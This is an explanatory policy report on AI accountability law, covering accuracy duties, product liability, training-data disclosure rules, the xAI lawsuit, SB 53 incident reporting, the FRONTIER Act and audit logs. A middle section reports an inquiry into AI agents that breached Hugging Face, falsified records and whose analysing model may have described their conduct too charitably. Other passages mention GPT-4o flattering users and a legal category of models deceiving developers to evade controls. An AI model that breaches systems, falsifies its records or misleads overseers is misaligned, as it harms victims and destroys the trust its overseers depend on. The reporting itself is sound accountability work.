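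The wrong date of birth might have come from a web page, or the model might have guessed it. There is probably no page that reports the murders. The model may have combined the man's details, learned from some texts, with the pattern of crime reports, learned from many others. If so, a search of the training data would find nothing false to delete. The right to know the source may also be of little use here, since a company with no record linking the output to its training data can say that no information is available.

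The duty of accuracy is more useful to the complainant, because a regulator can establish that a statement is false without knowing what caused it. A remedy is harder to find. Filters and web search change what users see but not the model's weights. Retraining without the man's data would be expensive, and another run might produce a different false story.

In its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, published in April 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes the position that how accurate a generative model must be depends on what it is for. For example, a model that helps game designers with storylines can attach invented facts to real people, but a model that summarises customers' complaints has to get the facts about each customer right. If a developer has not built its model for uses that require accuracy, the ICO expects it to take steps to prevent such uses,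 for instance through its contracts with customers.

The ICO also expects developers to know whether their training data consist of accurate facts, historical information, opinions, inferences or AI-generated text about people. Developers should understand and document how the accuracy of these data affects the outputs. The call for evidence left the right to correction for a later consultation.

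The ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* reports that several respondents, including a large developer, objected that nobody could verify all the personal data in a training set, because there is often no reliable source to check the data against. The ICO accepted that such checks have limits. But it maintained that inaccurate training data lead to inaccurate outputs, and that accurate data "can constrain the margin of error" even though they do not stop a model from inventing things.

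This is reasonable as a statement about averages. A developer could document the effect by training small models on cleaner and dirtier data and comparing their error rates. That would not help the Norwegian complainant, whose question was about one answer. The ICO had asked for evidence on how to measure the relationship between inaccurate data and inaccurate outputs, so it did not assume that developers already knew how.

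The responses also show how easily each company can leave responsibility to another. Developers told the ICO that the businesses and consumers who use a model are mainly responsible for its accuracy, since they decide what it is for. A respondent from financial services thought developers remained primarily accountable. One law firm warned that if a disclaimer is enough to comply, developers may put less effort into making their models accurate.

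Dnes argues in *Generative AI* that the GDPR mostly regulates the data that go into a system, while generative AI can harm people by producing information that nobody put in. He considers it excessive to apply the full rules on input data because an output might need correcting, unless there is evidence of harm from the output. In the murder case, the output alone was enough to establish harm. His argument therefore supports acting on false outputs directly, which may be more practical than purifying the training data.

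### Liability for a defective product

People who suffer physical harm will soon find it easier to claim compensation in the EU. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

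The directive deals with the imbalance of evidence in two ways. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets. The directive also contains several rebuttable presumptions:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
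|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes | The defect caused the damage |
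| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose the garden centre launches a new chatbot under its own name in 2027. A customer describes a mushroom she has picked, and the chatbot tells her it is safe to eat. She eats it and suffers permanent liver damage. She can sue the garden centre as manufacturer of the chatbot, and may also be able to sue the developer of the underlying model as manufacturer of a component.

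A screenshot of the conversation and her hospital records should make the claim plausible. She then asks the court to order disclosure of the chatbot's logs, its system prompt and any tests on questions about mushrooms. If the defendants fail to hand over what the court orders, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. If they comply, the tests might show that the chatbot often describes poisonous mushrooms as edible, which would be good evidence of a defect. Such a defect typically causes poisoning, so the court would presume that it caused hers.

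The evidence would be less clear if, for example, the defendants had run no tests on mushrooms and the chatbot gave the right answer when her lawyer repeated the question. She could then argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. Under the directive's recitals, she would not have to explain how the AI system works or why its features make causation hard to prove. But she must still persuade the court that a defect is likely, and the directive does not specify how likely it must be.

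The defendants might respond by showing that she ate a different mushroom from the one she described, or that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If she ignored a clear warning, the court could reduce her compensation. She has to connect the product to her injury, mostly through the conversation and her medical records, but she never has to identify the training pages behind the answer.

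The weak point in her claim is whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the physical product. The new directive's recitals likewise state that information is not a product. The garden centre could argue that its chatbot only supplied information. The customer would reply that the software is a product and malfunctioned when it generated the answer. I find her argument stronger, because a chatbot produces its own answers while a newspaper prints what someone wrote, but no court has settled the matter.

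The directive also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. A novelist cannot use it to claim lost royalties, and the Norwegian complainant could not use it to claim for damage to his reputation.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more of these people. It covered fault-based claims under national law. A court could presume that the defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care had caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved that the breach had occurred, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused her damage.

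The patient with the one-in-three chance failed because she could not prove that link. If the developer had been careless in using the unreliable health pages, a court might have accepted that the pages were reasonably likely to have influenced the answer. It could then have presumed causation unless the developer disproved it. For systems that the EU does not classify as high-risk, the court would also have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult for her. She would still have had to prove the carelessness, and the proposal offered rights to disclosure to help with this only in high-risk cases.

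In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal has little effect on people with physical injuries, who can sue under the product directive without proving fault. People with other kinds of harm depend on national law and on what each country's courts accept as proof that careless training led to an output.

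### An inquiry that left out the cause

Before anyone can argue about liability for a serious incident, someone has to find out what happened. Three researchers conducted the only outside inquiry into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in a six-day visit limited to seven agreed questions. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Goyal and colleagues note, so the researchers depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

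The questions included which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they concealed their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also lists subjects that the agreement left out and the investigation did not examine: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A claimant trying to prove a wrongful act and a causal link would want to start with these subjects.

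The researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. These precautions were sensible, but they ruled out the most direct test of causation, which is to change the instructions and see whether the model still behaves the same way. The researchers also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets, which OpenAI compiled.

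The researchers were able to check how complete the data were. At first they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected with keyword searches. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided about 1,300. They then took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and looked for the transcripts in which the agents had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

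Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The researchers caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, though every case they found was small and easy to spot.

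OpenAI had the right to redact the published report and used it to limit verbatim quotations from the agents' chains of thought to thirty. The researchers' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. The researchers state that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions.

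## What do laws requiring disclosure of training data achieve?

California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, whether or not anyone has complained about it. By contrast, OpenAI chose to invite the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the EU, general-purpose AI models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for older models, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

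### Twelve topics and a standard form

The text of the California law, in Counsel Stack's *California § 3111*, lists twelve topics but prescribes no format, so each developer writes its own summary and posts it on its own website. The EU has a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls it a "common minimal baseline". The two laws compare as follows:

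| Subject | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets by name, private datasets in general terms, and the domains that supplied the most scraped content |
| Size | Number of data points, which can be a range | One of three broad bands for each type of content |
| Content and purpose | Types of data, and how they serve the system's purpose | Types of content, such as text or images |
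| Rights | Whether any data are under copyright, trade mark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them | Steps taken to respect opt-outs from text and data mining |
| People | Whether the data include personal information or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used data from its own users |
| Processing | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data | Steps taken to remove illegal content |
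| Dates | When collection took place, and when the developer first used the data | Latest date of collection |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Whether the developer used any |

The California law applies to generative AI released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free services. It exempts systems that only provide security or operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

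The laws' penalties differ much more than the topics they cover. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. California's attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. That is trivial for a large developer if a missing summary counts as one violation, but perhaps not if a court counts one violation per user. Private individuals can sue under the same law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect the penalty.

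### What a reader learns from a summary

Suppose the novelist from earlier wants to know whether OpenAI used her book. OpenAI's California summary lists four broad sources: publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, the company began collecting data around 2018 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). She can infer that the data might include a novel on the open web. But the summary names no datasets and covers OpenAI's systems together, so she can't find out whether a particular model was trained on her book, or even on novels.

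Google's summary is similarly short and covers products from Search to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledges that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information, which is probably true of every large model trained on the web. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) rates Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three, but finds none specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

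OpenAI has also completed the EU form for GPT-5.5, and this summary at least covers a single model. The most useful entries on the form are the names of datasets. If a developer lists Books3, the novelist can look for her title in that collection and come close to learning whether the model was trained on her book. If her book reached the developer in a private dataset, she may learn nothing from a general description of it.

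Developers must list the 10% of scraped domains that supplied the most content, or 5% if they are small companies, PYMNTS reported. A developer that scraped ten million domains would therefore list one million. A small gardening website could easily fall outside that million, so its owner couldn't conclude from its absence that the developer hadn't scraped it. If the site were listed, the owner would know that the developer took something from it, but not whether that included the page about bananas.

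Even how to rank the domains is unclear. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the 10% could apply to each type of content separately or to all types combined, and that the form didn't specify how to measure size. If a developer ranked all domains together by file size, sites full of video would push sites full of text off the list.

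### Matching disclosure to the question

Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into five levels, and work out the minimum level that each aim requires:

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the datasets, such as their size, sources and processing | Did the developer use any personal data? |
| 1b | Facts about the supply chain, such as licences, vendors and the pay of data workers | Did the developer license the books it used? |
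| 2a | A yes or no answer on whether a given item is in the data | Is my book in there? |
| 2b | Part of the data, such as a random sample | Does the data represent the people who will use the model? |
| 2c | All the data | All of the above, and questions nobody has thought of yet |

An author who wants to confirm that a developer used her book, or a person who wants to know whether it used her personal data, needs level 2a disclosure, which no current law requires. AB 2013 and the EU form mostly require level 1 disclosure, from which the author can learn that the data include copyrighted books and the other person can learn that they include personal information.

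Level 2b would not help either of them. An auditor with a random sample of 1,000 documents could estimate that 10% of the data are in Spanish, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But if the full dataset has 260 million documents, the chance that the sample includes a particular hospital record is 1 in 260,000.

Some open projects already offer something like level 2a. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 policy memo, describes a search tool for ROOTS, the dataset behind the BLOOM language model. The tool returns matching snippets with potentially sensitive information blacked out. A commercial developer could offer searches without publishing its data, although it might worry that competitors would use thousands of queries to map its sources.

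Someone would also have to define what counts as a match, since exact searches miss near-copies, as the retraining experiments showed. For personal data, the developer would have to check who was asking, because otherwise anyone could query a medical dataset to find out whether a neighbour's record was in it.

Even an honest disclosure is also hard to verify from outside. Shen and colleagues distinguish precision, meaning that the developer used the data it disclosed, from recall, meaning that it disclosed all the data it used. Tests on the model can give some evidence of precision, but recall is much harder to test because the tester must first guess what is missing. A regulator with access to the data could check both more directly, if the developer handed over everything.

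### What happened with food labels

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires. AB 2013 acquired many aims in the legislature. A committee wanted Californians to make informed purchases, and the California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data was used to train systems that might evaluate them. Meanwhile, objections from industry weakened the disclosure requirement. "A description" of the datasets became "a high-level summary", and developers could give the number of data points as a range.

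Advocates of these laws often compare them to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues use the same comparison to illustrate the enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that labels on 48% of products misstated the vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the US Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

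False summaries of training data should be even harder to catch than false juice labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can determine the number of data points in a training set by examining the finished model.

Developers also have a reason to disclose little, because a detailed summary could give a copyright owner the evidence she needs to sue. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so $2,500 for a vague summary may look cheap. Meta's record fits this explanation. In 2023, after a copyright lawsuit had brought up Meta's use of Books3 for the first Llama model, the company released Llama 2 with one paragraph describing the training data and a page of safety and bias analysis, according to the Hugging Face memo. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, since other leading developers were becoming more secretive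 at the time.

Even an accurate and complete summary may not change what companies do. When US law made sesame a labelled allergen, more products began listing it as an ingredient. Companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much sesame than too little. Google similarly benefits from stating that its data "may include" copyrighted and personal material, because such a broad admission makes it hard to accuse the company of hiding anything.

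Consumers may also have no alternative to models whose training data they object to. If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, someone who objects can only stop using such models. Most people won't read long technical summaries, so Shen and colleagues recommend writing them for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others.

A survey of 400 people in several countries suggests that this audience problem extends beyond training data. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% of ordinary users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks, so the exact percentages may not apply to the general public.

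### How many developers comply

Early compliance with the EU rule was poor. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models, with far less detail than the form requires.

By August 2026, when the Commission could begin imposing fines, many more summaries had appeared. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin assessed 39 and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The timing suggests that the threat of fines helped, though companies had also had a year to prepare. The lab found some summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by stumbling on a dedicated page, so a few of the missing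 20 may exist. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models without a discoverable summary, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted summaries of their training data under California's disclosure law by the time Shen and colleagues published their study in January 2026. The summaries are short, and it is unclear whether they satisfy the law, because neither the statute nor any court has said how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

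The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023. Smith and colleagues report that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and that training data remained especially opaque, with little disclosure about copyright and licensing. Changes in the indicators and in the companies scored may explain part of the fall. The 2025 scores predate AB 2013 and the EU's power to impose fines, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging the two laws' effects.

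### Balanced data and biased models

Legislators often hope that disclosure will reveal biased data and so prevent biased outputs. The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as some used in healthcare, by requiring training data to be "sufficiently representative". But Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

An imbalanced dataset doesn't necessarily produce a biased model, because the developer can correct for the imbalance during training. Suppose a dataset has 900 examples from one group and 100 from another. If the training algorithm gives each of the 100 nine times the weight, both groups have the same total influence on the average error. An inspector who saw only the data would predict a bias that the developer had already corrected, at least in part. The correction may be incomplete because the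 100 examples still contain less variety than the 900.

Complete and accurate training data can still produce a faulty model. If a company's managers used to turn down qualified women, a model trained to imitate their decisions from a complete and accurate record will probably do the same. Training can also introduce a fault that the data do not contain, as when OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

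A summary of training data describes D in θ = A(D, s), but a model's bias also depends on the training algorithm, A. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data, which might reveal a correction made at that stage. Shen and colleagues say that no transparency law covers reweighting inside the training algorithm. Measuring the fairness gap in a model's outputs is therefore a better check for bias than reading a summary of its data.

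### xAI's case against California

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing AB 2013. The company argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI later argued that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

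The free speech argument depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which states can require more easily.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data might in theory qualify as a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own datasets or methods to be unusually sensitive. On free speech, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more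 extensive than necessary.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes much of his reasoning. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. On vagueness, he noted that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

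The ruling was only about whether to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers.

Accepting vaguer summaries makes it easier for California to show that they reveal no trade secrets, but harder to show that they help anyone. Shen and colleagues support better disclosure, yet xAI could use their criticism of the first summaries as evidence that theSUMMARIES are unhelpful. xAI, in turn, has difficulty arguing that the summaries reveal trade secrets, because its own names only broad groups of sources and it is hard to see what a rival could learn from that.

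xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over.

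LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that a decision accepting xAI's free speech arguments would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose safety information. If the judges instead rule only that xAI failed to identify a trade secret, those laws would be largely unaffected.

### Uses that don't require tracing an output

A summary of training data can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, but disclosure has several uses that don't require such an explanation. For instance, an author who sues a developer for copying her book to train a model has to show that the developer copied it, not that the book caused an output. The name of a dataset can give her enough grounds to sue, and the court can then order the developer to let her inspect the data, as one did in a case authors brought against OpenAI.

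Court proceedings also allow someone to challenge an implausible disclosure. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found this "rather fanciful". Readers of a public summary have no comparable way to demand an explanation.

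Disclosure would also help people who want developers to stop using their data. Removing information from a finished model is difficult, but a developer can delete a person's record from its dataset before training the next model, if that person knows to ask. Deletion would not have been enough for the Norwegian complainant, because the murder story was probably never in the data.

Researchers have made important discoveries in datasets that developers published in full. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that Stability AI had drawn on to train Stable Diffusion. The discovery was reason enough to clean up the dataset, with no need to trace a generated picture back to one of those images. Finding them required level 2c disclosure, because a summary would have described the dataset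 as billions of captioned images from the web.

Another use is to check whether a model has already seen the questions in a test. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them were in the training data. If the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest, its score is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

A hospital that relied on this score would overestimate the model's performance on new questions by more than ten percentage points. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that prominent AI researchers raised this kind of contamination in a brief supporting California. But AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose which tests were in their data. The exam's authors would need level 2a to query the data for each question.

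## Which other proposals would close the gap or work around it?

A summary of training data doesn't show how the data shaped the model. Other proposals go further, and each takes a different view of the link between inputs and outputs. Supporters of compulsory inspections think an expert with enough access can judge a model without tracing its answers back to its inputs. Engineers who want better logs hope to narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Advocates of public research expect scientists to measure the link one day. Pooled royalties would pay authors without anyone having to measure the link.

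### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to them in the EU and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

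The documents the AI Act requires cover more than the public summary. A developer has to record where its training data came from and how it selected, cleaned and filtered the data. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones, also received questions about their additional duties. The office opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies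 that build on other companies' models. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August.

No record links a training page to an answer, so even a willing developer can't hand one over. But an evaluation can produce new evidence. If the Commission's experts controlled the whole input, they could repeat the deletion tests that xAI described after Grok praised Hitler, and check whether the company had blamed the right instructions. Testing training data the same way would mean retraining the model.

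### Reportable incidents in California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mostly on companies' own reports. A California Assembly analysis calls it "a very light-touch approach". Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

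- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
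- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

So a developer whose weights are stolen has to report the theft under the first heading only if someone is injured. That condition is probably also why the duty did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include the cause. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see only an anonymised annual overview, starting in 2027.

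The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this design on the grounds that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so the law is meant to produce the information lawmakers need for better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, gives a similar rationale but adds that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's narrow definition works against that aim because it leaves out most near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to teach them much.

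Enforcement is another weakness. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

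### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses much of SB 53's language but drops the injury condition, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident, as the Hugging Face breach probably would have. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident.

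The bill would also give outsiders a right of access. A developer with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety plan. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

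Both kinds of inspector could get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The company could restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. It could also redact the public version of a report, but the Commerce Department could read the original and decide whether a redaction was too broad. This would help settle the dispute over publication that has held up voluntary access.

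The companies would still choose and pay their inspectors. An auditor's fee could not depend on the result. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
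| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Bill in committee |
| Who can look inside | The Commission | No outsider has a right to | Auditors and licensed verifiers |
| Deadline for incidents | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day |
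| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the most that California can seek for one violation.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal only with catastrophes. An auditor checking safeguards against biological weapons has no reason to check whether the model copied a novel or made up a murder. She could also find that a safeguard fails without knowing what in the training data caused the failure, and that may be enough for her purpose.

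### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the industry's pace. The first three concern what outsiders can find out.

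*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal under which companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.

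Such evaluators could learn things that testing the finished model cannot reveal, such as which reward a team changed before a model began to flatter its users. But they would learn only what the staff know, and OpenAI's staff did not realise before the launch how sycophantic GPT-4o had become.

Critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei's September essay on the same theme had already drawn this objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the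 November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A rule can favour a leading company even if it applies equally to everyone. If inspections cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, and one with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Anthropic has also already adopted some of the proposed measures, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost its rivals.

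The objection is strongest against rules on the industry's pace, which could preserve the leader's advantage. It is weaker against outside evaluators, who would examine the leader too, and a law can exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does. Amodei writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. A better test for capture is probably who appoints the evaluators and who decides what they may publish.

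Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law.

### Logs that show what changed

Inspectors need records to examine. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which version of the model gave the advice, what instructions it had, and who approved it. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and emails.

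The researchers propose an audit trail, a single chronological log that ties each version of a model to its data, settings, test results and approvals. It also records waivers, such as a manager's decision to allow a launch despite a failed test. Shared identifiers would connect the developer's log to those of the companies that fine-tune or deploy the model. The researchers have released software for keeping such a log and describe the extra work as modest.

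The log has to be tamper-evident, meaning nobody can alter it unnoticed. A common method uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash completely. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone rewrites an old entry, its new hash won't match the copy in the next entry.

Suppose the garden centre keeps a perfect log for its chatbot:

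- **1 October.** The chatbot moves to a new version of the underlying model.
- **3 October.** An employee shortens the system prompt and deletes a warning about wild food.
- **4 October.** The software starts retrieving pages from a foraging website.
- **6 October.** The chatbot tells a customer that a poisonous mushroom is edible.

Any of the three changes, alone or in combination, could have caused the answer. The log shows their order, but the latest change isn't necessarily the cause. To find the cause, an investigator has to ask the question again many times under each of the eight combinations of old and new settings. The log makes this experiment possible by recording exactly which settings to restore.

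If the new model is responsible, the investigator next checks the developer's log, where she might learn that the new version was trained on a dataset of 260 million documents. She can't remove these one at a time to test their effects, so she can't trace the cause beyond the dataset. Logs are most useful for recent changes that someone can easily reverse, such as the code update behind Grok's posts. A company may still be reluctant to keep a log, because a record of waivers would also be good evidence for anyone who sues it.

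### Proof that a dataset was used

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but the entry could have been false from the start. A developer could log one dataset and train on another. Publishing the dataset's hash before training doesn't prevent this, since it proves only that the file existed.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check a developer's record of how a model was trained. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and commits to a record of the data, their order, the code and the random choices. An auditor picks some of the intervals between saved copies, repeats the training for each, and compares the result with the copy the developer saved at the end of that interval. The auditor has to allow for small rounding differences between chips.

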